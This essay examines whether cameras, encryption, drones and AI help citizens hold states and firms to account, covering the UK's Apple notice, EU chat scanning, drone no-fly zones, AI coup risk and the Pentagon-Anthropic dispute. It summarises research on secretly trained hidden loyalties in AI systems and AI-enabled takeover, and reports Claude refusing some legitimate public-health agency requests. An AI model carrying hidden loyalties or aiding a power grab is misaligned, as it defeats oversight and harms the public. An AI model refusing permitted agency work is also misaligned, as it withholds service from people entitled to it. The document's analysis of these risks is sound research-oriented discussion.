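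For almost two years the British government would not confirm that it had served Apple with a notice. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected the argument that confirming this would harm national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government defended the notice by comparing the power to a judge's authority to let police search a home or a parcel. The government said that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

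But a search warrant opens one home, while the notice led to every British customer losing a security feature, and they had no way to object until newspapers reported it. The secrecy also affected elected politicians, as the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts. According to two members of the US Congress, Britain had let Apple discuss the matter with the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to give Congress further details.

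American pressure helped mainly Americans. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended when circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. Carmichael and colleagues did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The hearing on Apple's new challenge and a claim by campaign groups should take place in the first half of 2027.

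### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Since the company cannot read encrypted messages, a program would have to check each message on the user's phone before it is encrypted, a method called client-side scanning. Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact. Critics say a message is no longer private if the sender's phone can report it, and that a government could later add other material to the search.

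Member states argued about this for years. Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material* reports that Denmark put compulsory orders back into the text when it took over the Council presidency in July 2025. That November the governments agreed on voluntary scanning instead. Patrick Breyer, a former MEP and longtime opponent, called the agreement "a Trojan Horse", saying it would make warrantless mass scanning permanent (Euronews, 2025).

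The EU already had temporary rules that let companies scan messages voluntarily. They lapsed on April 3, 2026, and in July the Parliament and the Council restored them until April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). In the Council, only Hungary voted against restoring them. France voted in favour, but in a statement published by the Council of the European Union (2026) it expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion of encrypted messages, which it considered too broad.

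Negotiations on permanent rules continued in early December. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament would allow only targeted scanning with a judge's approval, while the Council and the Commission disagreed. Negotiators provisionally excluded encrypted content in late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A leaked proposal from Ireland, which now holds the Council presidency, then put that exclusion in doubt.

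The German Bar Association warned that the Irish text would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages and could open the way to client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Signal could still refuse to scan because the proposal concerns voluntary scanning, but a company under political pressure might find that harder once the law no longer explicitly protected encryption.

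### AI and the search for flaws in encryption

American officials are now considering controls on the search for flaws in encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google have told the NSA that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break widely used ciphers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

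On December 2 the NSA publicly warned of a significant threat, and a group of technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some current encryption, but said these posed no immediate danger and did not affect the new standards.

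Keeping the details secret for a while is reasonable because organisations need time to replace vulnerable systems. The longer-term plans are more contentious. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Such limits could hinder criminals, but also a future researcher like Matt Blaze who might be checking a cipher the government designed.

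### Who did the controls restrain?

The export rules barely restrained anyone who could get encryption from outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. A foreign ministry could buy one of those. The rules did restrain American companies, ordinary customers who used whatever encryption came with their browser, and people such as Bernstein who asked for permission.

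But the controls could be useful without stopping everybody. Most people never change a default setting, so keeping strong encryption out of popular products may have left the messages of many NSA targets readable, including those of some foreign officials. Any such successes are secret, so outsiders cannot say that the policy failed as intelligence work.

Police lost little at first when the controls ended. American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps, and the report for 2012 was the first to record cases, four in all, in which encryption stopped investigators from reading what they intercepted. The figures omit locked phones and wiretaps that investigators didn't request because encryption would have made them useless. Police complained much more after Apple encrypted iPhones by default in 2014 and WhatsApp finished encrypting messages by default in 2016.

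Defaults therefore seem to matter more than whether strong encryption exists somewhere. Martin notes that two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew about an access scheme. The millions of abuse reports from services that openly scan support the officials' argument, at least for careless offenders. Organised criminals, however, paid thousands of euros a year for special phones, and neither a notice to Apple nor a scan of Messenger would have revealed what they wrote on them.

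On this record, controls on popular products restrain opportunistic criminals and everyone else who uses them, but have much less effect on sophisticated adversaries. Governments and large institutions were the most likely to get exceptions. The US government never had to use 40-bit keys itself, and banks got strong encryption for their foreign customers about three years before those customers could readily get it for their private correspondence.

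## What do drone rules show?

A camera drone costs a few hundred dollars and gives its owner a view that once required a helicopter. Journalists have flown drones to film police using force on protesters and to check on companies. *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026) cites a news investigation that used thermal drone footage as evidence that a power plant serving Elon Musk's AI business was breaking clean-air rules.

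Drones can hit aeroplanes, so the safety case for controlling them is stronger than the case for limiting filming or encryption. That also makes safety a more convincing pretext for restricting drones.

### The dangers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, receives more than a hundred reports a month of drones near airports. In pilots' reports to a NASA safety database, drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of near misses with passenger planes at the thirty busiest American airports in 2024. Both counts depend on what pilots glimpsed at high speed, so some of the objects may have been balloons or birds.

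Drones rarely collide with aircraft, but in January 2025 a hobbyist's drone made a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, which put the plane out of service while the fires were still burning. Drone sightings can also disrupt airports without a collision. Gatwick, near London, repeatedly closed its runway over three days in December 2018, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a pilot, and no clear picture of a drone has emerged.

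Criminals use drones too. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. In 2024 the American state of Georgia announced 150 arrests in an investigation of drone smuggling into its prisons. In 2018 attackers detonated two drones carrying explosives near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as he gave a speech. Mexican drug cartels have dropped bombs from drones.

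Flight rules do little about most of these criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws, but are more useful against careless people. The Los Angeles hobbyist had flown the drone more than a mile, out of his sight and into a closed zone, so prosecutors had a simple case and he pleaded guilty.

### Whom each rule binds

| Control | What it does | Whom it binds | Position of police and other agencies |
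|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rules, known as Part 107 (2016) | Require a test and a licence, and keep drones below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight | Anyone flying for work, including journalists. Hobbyists have a lighter version | Can certify their own pilots and fly under separate approvals |
| Remote ID (in full force since 2024) | Makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, and usually the pilot's position | Nearly everyone with a drone that needs registration | The armed forces are exempt, and the FAA can excuse other agencies for sensitive work |
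| Temporary flight restrictions | Close an area of airspace for a period | Whoever the notice names, sometimes only drone pilots | Usually exempt, and often the ones who asked for the closure |
| Limits on foreign-made drones (widened in December 2025) | Stop most new foreign models from getting the radio approval they need for sale | Makers and sellers, and so future buyers. People can keep flying drones they own | Security departments can clear particular models |
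| Powers to disable drones | Allow jamming, seizure or destruction | Anyone whose drone an agency judges a threat | Only agencies have them. Congress extended them to trained state and local police in December 2025 |

Part 107 is the most neutral of these. Its limits are based on physical risk, and the FAA has loosened some of them as the risk became easier to manage. Rob Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist, called the original rules "very sensible" in Crooks and Liars (2016), although they banned flying at night and over people. Since 2021, pilots have been able to do both without a waiver under certain conditions.

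Remote ID has a reasonable safety purpose but unequal effects. Anyone nearby can pick up the broadcast with a phone app, so bystanders can spot police drones as well as private ones. But only the authorities can match the broadcast number to a name in the FAA's register. Schneier saw a similar inequality between an officer's badge and a citizen's identity card. The broadcast can also lead the people being filmed to the person filming them.

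Drone hobbyist Tyler Brennan and his shop, RaceDayQuads, challenged the rule as constant surveillance without a warrant. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the challenge because people generally can't expect their location to be private while flying drones outdoors. The court left room for later cases about particular uses of the data. A photographer whom police had tracked down and harassed might have a better claim than Brennan, but could bring it only after the harassment.

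The limits on foreign-made drones respond to a different worry, that Chinese equipment could send data to Beijing or stop working in a crisis. Police departments have also relied heavily on the Chinese manufacturer DJI, so the limits are not aimed at people who watch the police. But the leading American maker, Skydio, stopped selling to consumers in 2023, and drones built for agencies cost far more. Freelancers will probably find it harder than police forces to replace drones that wear out.

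### The growth of police drones

Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. By 2023 about 1,400 American police departments had drones, but only about fifteen had permission to fly them to calls beyond the pilot's sight. In 2025 the FAA made that permission much quicker to get, and the number of departments with it rose rapidly.

Police have good uses for permission to fly drones out of the operator's sight. A drone can show that the "gun" in a caller's report is a cigarette lighter before an armed officer arrives. But the same permission lets police follow someone across a city, while a journalist must normally keep the drone in view.

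Private operators can also apply to fly drones out of their sight. *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules* (Shepardson, 2026) describes the application process as long and sometimes costly. A planned FAA rule would end that process for certified operators. The rule was still unfinished in late September, when fifteen states and a Texas county sued over the FAA's environmental review of it. Parcel companies stand to gain most from the rule, and it is less clear whether a lone photographer could meet its conditions.

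Federal agencies have much larger aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security flew Predator drones, a type first built for the military, over protests in Los Angeles in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Journalist Sues FAA Over Drone No Fly Zone*.

### Ferguson, 2014

The clearest evidence that officials have misused airspace rules concerns news helicopters. In August 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the FAA agreed to a police request to restrict more than 37 square miles of airspace for twelve days. Police said someone had shot at their helicopter. The Associated Press used the Freedom of Information Act to get recordings of the FAA's telephone calls. Its article *Ferguson No-Fly Zone Intended To Keep Media Away From Protests* quotes an FAA manager saying of the police, "They finally admitted it really was to keep the media out."

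The first version of the ban also disrupted airliners using St Louis airport. Managers looked for wording that would admit airliners but not journalists, but the FAA had no such category. They chose a weaker restriction that legally allowed accredited news aircraft to enter. One official said it usually kept the press out anyway, because "they don't understand the difference". Nobody told the St Louis television stations that their helicopters could enter. One station filmed from above 3,000 feet, which its news director called "less than ideal".

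The Los Angeles Times' *Officials deny Ferguson no-fly zone was designed to keep out media* (2014) reports that officials denied closing the airspace to keep reporters away. Police had a possible safety reason, a reported shooting at a helicopter, and a manager says on recordings that they were also "a little concerned" about other dangers. But the helicopter had no damage, police could not produce an incident report, and an FAA manager called the shooting "rumors".

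The public learned all this in November, more than two months after the restriction ended, and only because the FAA records its calls and a law let reporters request the recordings. A better camera would not have shown anyone why the airspace was closed.

### Standing Rock, 2016

Two years later, thousands of people camped in North Dakota to oppose an oil pipeline near the lands of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. Native American drone pilots filmed the construction and the police. According to a letter from the ACLU (2016), the FAA imposed at least three flight bans between late October and December, the first with a radius of seven miles and the others four miles.

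AVweb's *Standing Rock TFR About Safety* gives the FAA's reasons in full. The agency wanted to protect police aircraft and people on the ground, and it was investigating a report that someone had flown a drone threateningly near a police helicopter. It said journalists could fly in the zone if they met its licensing rules and coordinated beforehand, but no journalist who met the rules had asked. The ACLU reports that the FAA had turned down at least one indigenous videographer who had been there for months. Both accounts could be true if the videographer had no licence.

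Levine had a licence, so he applied. A sheriff's spokesman told him that drones would never get permission, which contradicted the FAA. A few days later the FAA gave him a waiver, apparently the first for a journalist, but only for a circle with a radius of half a nautical mile. The closed zone had a radius of four nautical miles, so the waiver covered less than 2% of it. Levine centred the circle on the protest camp, which left out the bridge where police and protesters had clashed and the site where the company planned to drill under the river.

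He also had to contact the police operations centre before and after every flight (McNabb, 2016). This helps keep drones away from helicopters, but it also warns the police that someone is about to film them.

In a case from Standing Rock, drone footage helped a citizen fight a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged Aaron Turgeon, a rapper, with endangering a police plane by flying a drone over the camp. A judge cleared him in 2017 after examining footage from the drone and from phones, according to InsideSources. Turgeon said that police had tried to take the drone, and that without it he would have had no video to show he never flew towards the plane.

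### Immigration enforcement, 2025 and 2026

On October 1, 2025, during an immigration crackdown in Chicago, the FAA banned nearly all private drones within 15 nautical miles of the city centre until October 12. DHS had requested the ban, which covered more than 935 square miles. DroneXL (2025) cites a report that it was probably the largest of its kind in the United States. According to The Spokesman-Review, Customs and Border Protection, a part of DHS, told reporters that there was a "credible threat" of people using small drones against officers. The agency did not publicly identify any such threat.

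Police and homeland security drones and some commercial drones could still fly. The War Zone's *Massive Drone No-Fly Zone Imposed Over Greater Chicago Area* reports that news organisations could apply for a waiver. The restrictions did not apply to aircraft with pilots on board, so a television station with a helicopter could keep filming while a freelancer with a drone could not. As in Commey's model of withheld AI, the delay affected those who had no substitute.

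The next restriction was nationwide. On January 16, 2026, nine days after an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet to the side of, or 1,000 feet above, any DHS facility or "mobile asset", including vehicles. Earlier notices had covered military and nuclear convoys and mostly advised pilots to stay away. EFF notes that most temporary restrictions last a few hours, but this one was due to last 21 months.

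Nobody could reliably obey the ban, because immigration agents often drove unmarked or rented cars, and it closed about a square mile of sky around each car wherever it went. Minneapolis covers less than sixty square miles, and the government had sent more than 3,000 agents to the area. The president of the National Press Photographers Association called the zone "moving, effectively invisible" in PetaPixel's *FAA Lifts Blanket Aerial Ban It Placed to Protect ICE Activity* (2026). Levine, who had been filming protests there by drone, stopped flying at once.

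Pilots who broke the rules could face criminal charges, fines and the loss of their licence, and agencies could destroy a drone they considered a threat. Later in January, the FAA also told its investigators to send qualifying airspace violations to its lawyers, and no longer let investigators choose a more lenient response (DroneXL, 2026).

The notice invited people with "overriding reasons of public interest" to arrange flights in advance. Its examples, reproduced in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), include law enforcement, firefighting and disaster response, but not journalism. A reporter who wanted to film immigration agents with a drone would first have had to contact the agents' own department or the FAA.

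Levine, represented by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, sued in March and in April asked the court to suspend the rule for DHS vehicles. Within a week, the FAA replaced the rule with its *National Security Advisory for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations* (2026), which only advises pilots to avoid these vehicles, although agencies may still seize or destroy a drone they judge to be a credible threat. The FAA told DRONELIFE (2026) that it had acted on "user feedback" and declined to discuss the lawsuit. The Reporters Committee's *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* credits the lawsuit, and the timing makes that likely.

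The case continues because Levine wants a ruling that the original ban was unlawful. The FAA's four-page official record of the decision consists of the notice and one email thread. An FAA employee later told the court that the aim was "ensuring the safety of the flying public" by warning drone pilots to keep away. The ACLU, which supports Levine, replies that the notice put pilots in more danger because it gave agencies more reasons to bring down their drones. It also points out that the FAA could already fine people up to $20,000 for deliberately or recklessly interfering with officers.

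The restriction affected photographers the same way whatever its purpose, but the ACLU suspects that the real aim was to stop people filming. It cites the timing, the thin record and officials' open hostility to cameras, but nothing as direct as the Ferguson recordings. Levine's own lawyer, Grayson Clary, gave 404 Media a more innocent explanation. He thinks officials added DHS to the end of an older rule without considering how much harder its vehicles are to identify than a warship.

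It is harder to say how much the public lost. Bystanders with phones recorded the shooting of Good and, eight days after the ban began, the shooting of Alex Pretti. The ban did not stop any of that footage. The public did lose wide views of protests and raids, which show things like how many agents took part and who moved first, but nobody has named a case that collapsed because those views were missing.

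### Drones and the First Amendment

Courts have widely recognised a right to film police from the ground, but are less settled on filming from the air. A 2013 Texas law makes it an offence to take drone pictures of private property, or people on it, to conduct surveillance. It also bans low flights over prisons, large stadiums and "critical infrastructure", which lawmakers later extended to oil and gas sites and large livestock farms. The law has exceptions for some police work, estate agents, utilities and university researchers, but none for journalists. It therefore protects firms as well as the state from observation.

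Two press associations and a reporter challenged the law. A federal judge ruled for them in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the flight bans regulate flying and not speech, and that protecting privacy justified the limits on surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

The privacy concern is serious, since a drone can see over a fence that blocks the view from the pavement. But a law written to protect privacy could have covered homes and gardens without covering oil fields, and could have held journalists and estate agents to the same standard.

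The ACLU argues that the Fifth Circuit overlooked decisions that apply the First Amendment whenever a law falls disproportionately on people engaged in expression. It cites two other appeals courts that treated making drone images as a First Amendment matter, though the drone operators lost both cases because the judges found the restrictions justified. Levine's case may give a clearer answer about filming officials, but as of early September the court had not set a date for argument.

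### What waivers achieved for journalists

Levine's waiver at Standing Rock let him film the camp. He hoped it would set a precedent, and wrote that it would now be "difficult if not impossible" to keep journalists out of similar no-fly zones. Ten years later, a broader restriction stopped him from flying his drone in his own city.

Larger organisations have done better. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the FAA grounded news drones at the Texas border in September 2021, while Fox News was filming thousands of migrants under a bridge. Fox, which had lawyers, licensed pilots and a national audience, asked for permission and was flying again within about a day. The indigenous videographers at Standing Rock lacked the paperwork, though they had been there for months and knew the scene much better than Levine did.

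Waivers can work for a planned event in a fixed place but are much less useful when news breaks suddenly. Under the January notice, a pilot could not have known where to ask for one. An automatic exemption for licensed pilots who keep clear of aircraft would be better. The ACLU asked for something close to this in 2016, along with published reasons for each closure and zones that are no larger and last no longer than safety requires.

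The fairness of a waiver also depends on who grants it. The FAA has some independence from the police, and it overruled a sheriff's office in Levine's favor. But it also helped police in Ferguson after learning what they wanted. A closure around a wildfire treats everyone alike and protects people who are visibly in danger. A closure creates an imbalance, even if it prevents some accidents, when the agency being observed requests it, keeps flying its own drones and gives its reasons only in private.

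Fixed, published zones are at least easy to obey, but harmless people still get arrested for flying in them. During the 2026 World Cup, authorities seized drones and arrested pilots near events. Skores (2026) reports in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that one of those facing charges was a 26-year-old who had been trying to film a church in Houston.

### Ukraine

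Even under looser rules, drones might not favour the weaker side for long. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian volunteers used ordinary camera drones from electronics shops to find Russian columns heading for Kyiv and passed their positions to the army. The drones did part of the work of reconnaissance aircraft, and Ukraine was quicker than Russia to exploit them.

Russia soon bought similar drones, learned to jam Ukraine's, and built its own in huge numbers. In 2024 it began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed, and Ukraine had to catch up. In May 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in the Kherson region and killed nearly 150 of them.

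Ukraine would still have been worse off without drones, because Russia would have had them anyway. Even after Ukraine lost its early advantage, drones helped it keep fighting a larger country. But Ukraine could respond to each Russian improvement because it had an army, factories and foreign money. A group of citizens facing its own government has none of these.

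## Would wide access to AI hold states and firms to account?

Wide access to AI would probably help citizens discover and explain more of what states and firms do, but it would not by itself hold anyone accountable. AI would also help states and firms, which have more data, staff and computing power than citizens do. Cameras, encryption and drones are better precedents for some AI capabilities than for others, because some uses of AI are as harmless as filming and others could be far more dangerous than flying a drone.

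### How AI compares with the precedents

| | Phone camera | End-to-end encryption | Camera drone | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm one user could do | Endanger an informant or an officer's family | Hide a serious crime from police | Bring down an aircraft or drop a bomb | Fraud and harassment with ordinary skills, dozens of breached organisations with hacking, possibly an epidemic with biology |
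| Mainly defends or attacks? | Observes | Defends | Observes, but can attack | Either, depending on the request |
| Ease of copying | Easy for footage | Very easy | Hard, because each drone is a machine | Very easy for published weights, hard for hosted models |
| Need for costly hardware | None beyond a phone | None | A few hundred dollars | None for hosted or small models, a large server for the best open ones |
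| Can anyone trace its use? | Sometimes, from the published video | Not the content, though some services record who contacted whom | Usually, by its radio broadcast | Yes on a provider's servers, rarely on the user's own machine |
| Does the state already have it? | Yes, on officers and in streets | Yes | Yes, including much larger ones | Yes, and sometimes earlier or with fewer limits |

Searching, transcribing and comparing documents are the uses of AI that most resemble a bystander filming an arrest. A malicious user can do only limited harm with them, and developers hardly restrict them. The case for keeping them unrestricted is about as strong as the case for allowing bystanders to film.

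Running a model privately is like encrypting a message. No company can read the requests and no government can recall a copy of the model, which protects journalists and fraudsters equally. Judging by the history of encryption, controls would mainly affect people who use whatever is easiest to get. But a model can add more to a crime than encryption can, because it can do part of the work as well as hide what people do.

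Help with hacking has more in common with drones. The same drone can film the police or carry a bomb, and the same model can test a voting system or break into one. Licensing makes some sense for both, but the licensing authority can refuse licences to people it finds inconvenient. However, a drone threatens what is near it, whereas one group used an AI model to attack about fifty organisations. The authorities can also temporarily close airspace to drones, but they can't restrict a model in this way once people have downloaded it.

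Societies have tolerated cameras, strong encryption and drones partly because one person can do only limited damage with them. If a model could help one person make a pathogen and start an epidemic, experience with those technologies would not be a reason to release it.

States can also get AI on better terms than the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests. A monitoring system gives each one a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the system cannot block anything. The Pentagon therefore has much of the privacy that citizens get only by running an open-weight model themselves.

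According to the court order, the ordinary commercial version of Claude also refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. Hugging Face met similar refusals during an attack and switched to a Chinese model.

### From capability to accountability

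Encryption keeps a message unreadable whether or not a judge approves. AI can also protect people without anyone else's cooperation. Someone who uses a model to find and remove spyware from their phone benefits immediately, even if nobody ever punishes the ministry that installed it.

Observing and contesting depend much more on institutions. AI might have helped with the paperwork for the King tape, the Ferguson telephone recordings and Levine's lawsuit over the drone ban, but it couldn't have replaced the television station, the public-records law or the court they relied on.

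A hypothetical example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose a citizens' group has a 20% chance of finding good evidence of an abuse, investigators take up half of the cases with good evidence, and a fifth of those end in a sanction. The chance of a sanction is then 2%. If AI raises the group's chance of finding evidence to 60%, that triples to 6%. But even a group that always found the evidence would get a sanction only 10% of the time. If investigators can handle only a fixed number of cases, better evidence might change which abuses they punish without increasing the total.

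AI should therefore help most where the authorities publish more than anyone has time to read, such as council accounts or police complaint files, and least where they publish nothing. The Pentagon's written case for blacklisting Anthropic in March 2026 was a four-page memorandum that anyone could have read in ten minutes, but Anthropic did not receive it until after it had sued.

Evidence alone is not enough against firms either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A court can act against a firm only if the firm has broken a rule and someone is able to bring a case. Customers and voters need less proof than courts do, so AI may be more useful for embarrassing firms and ministers than for convicting them.

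### Would equal access narrow the gap?

Suppose a ministry has a thousand analysts, a tenants' association has three volunteers, and both have equal access to AI that doubles what each person can do. The ministry's lead grows from the work of 997 people without AI to that of 1,994, but it still does about 333 times as much as the association.

AI may instead supply a skill that the association lacked altogether, such as statistics or a foreign language. The association then gains more than the ministry, which already employed people with that skill. Some evidence supports this effect, though the clearest case, the lone activist who broke into European political websites, is unpleasant.

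Wealth is still an advantage wherever more computing brings better results. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85. At that price, a group with $850 could make ten attempts, and an agency with $1 million could make nearly 12,000. The extra attempts probably become less useful after a while, but an agency that tests thousands of targets will find weaknesses that the group never looks for.

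Data is harder to distribute than models. A government holds tax records, police files and camera footage, while citizens have only what it releases or what they collect themselves. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. One likely example is an agency combining records that it may lawfully hold but never had the staff to read. Giving every citizen the same model would not take away that ability. A legal limit on what the agency may do with the records could protect citizens better, including those who never use AI.

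Citizens are still better off with equal access than with none. It is harder to say whether they should push more for their own access or for limits on the state, and the two goals can conflict.

### The danger of exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case that exclusive access would be worse than an unequal contest. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check.

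The paper identifies three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive might openly build AI systems that obey them personally. Someone might secretly train a loyalty into a system that other people then use. Or a few people might have sole access to AI much better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They could then run a huge number of copies, all working on the same plan, and nobody else would have comparable AI to detect or oppose that plan.

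Wide access matters mainly for the last of these. It could help outsiders notice a plot or defend their networks, but it would not let citizens stop an army of obedient machines. Publishing a model's weights would let more people look for a hidden loyalty, which is hard to find, but it would also spread that loyalty to everyone who built on the model.

The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* mostly divide power among institutions. The paper recommends that developers share their best systems with several independent parties, check those systems for hidden loyalties, and write rules against assisting a coup into their government contracts. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Giving a parliament or a court its own access might therefore meet the paper's aims without releasing the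 systems for public download.

The argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2025, so it relies on projections of how AI might develop and on how past coups worked. Its urgency depends on how far the best models are ahead of those available to everyone else. As long as open models are only months behind public ones, nobody outside the laboratories has exclusive use of a capability for long. The greater risk comes from models that a laboratory keeps for itself, especially if it uses them to build better ones and its lead grows.

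### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite danger, a destructive capability in too many hands. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Anyone could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have banned the ingredients. He suggests that do-it-yourself biology might one day similarly let anyone with basic training kill millions.

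Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The present way of governing makes this possible because states have limited power to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably settle problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few will want destruction even at great cost to themselves.

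Those few people are the central problem. Suppose a billion people could use such a weapon and each had a one in a hundred million chance of doing so. The expected number of attacks would be ten, and if each person decided independently, the chance that nobody attacked would be about 1 in 22,000. Ten malicious users out of a billion would hardly matter with cameras, because the good done by the others would far outweigh the harm. That reasoning fails when a single attack could be catastrophic and the well-meaning majority cannot undo the damage.

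Bostrom's remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In an extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. Few proposals would concentrate power more, since the same system could find every journalist's source and every opposition party meeting. Bostrom accepts that it could help a despot stay in power. The paper presents such surveillance as something civilisation might need to survive some inventions, without simply recommending it.

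The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology was moving towards cheap mass destruction and warned about the harms of relying too much on governance. The novices' poor results in the 2025 laboratory trial partly support his doubt. But one trial of older models cannot show where the trend leads, and both a pandemic and a permanent tyranny would be very hard to reverse.

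Bostrom's argument applies only to a capability that could devastate civilisation, so it is no reason to restrict document searches or ordinary programming. But one general model may have both these harmless skills and the dangerous one. In that case, the argument is a reason to withhold the whole model unless developers can remove the dangerous skill or reliably block it, which would let the public use the rest.

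People who fear state power have their own reason to support a narrow restriction on AI help with biology. If anyone could download working instructions for starting an epidemic, governments would want to watch everyone who might use them, and frightened voters would probably agree. Withholding one skill is much less intrusive than monitoring the entire population. But monitoring every request to a hosted model is also surveillance, so this argument holds only if the restriction stays narrow.

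### Regulation as a third option

In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called in The Wall Street Journal for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", in which law-abiding people with powerful AI would hold malicious users in check. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that this resembled giving everyone on Earth a very big gun. Strategists had found it hard enough to keep the balance between two nuclear powers stable, and Wroe saw little hope of quickly reaching one among 8.3 billion people.

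The comparison with guns is imperfect, because a gun can't stop a bullet, but a better model can repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it. Wroe's stronger point is that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. Wroe thinks this exception makes the strategy unreliable for hacking too. That doesn't quite follow, since defenders can distribute a software repair much faster than a vaccine, but by making the exception Zuckerberg concedes that balance fails for at least one capability.

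Wroe's main point is that there is an alternative to both open access and authoritarian control. Elected, accountable governments could regulate access, distribute AI fairly and release it cautiously enough for defenders to keep up. This seems right in principle. Democracies already license drugs and explosives without becoming dictatorships, and a parliament can change a bad rule more easily than a developer can take back published weights.

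Regulation becomes the third option Wroe describes only if it also binds the state and lets outsiders challenge its decisions, and that accountability is difficult to achieve. Wroe writes that nobody suggests access should be limitless for governments and choked off for everyone else. But in February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department forced two of those models offline without publishing details of its concern. An elected government took both steps, but the public had little chance to examine the reasons for the shutdown.

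### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was about whether a company may limit how a government uses its AI. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

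On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its products. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats its products as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even unrelated business. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on March 3.

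Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on buying technology for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27: Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims | September 25: two judges to one ruled for the Pentagon |
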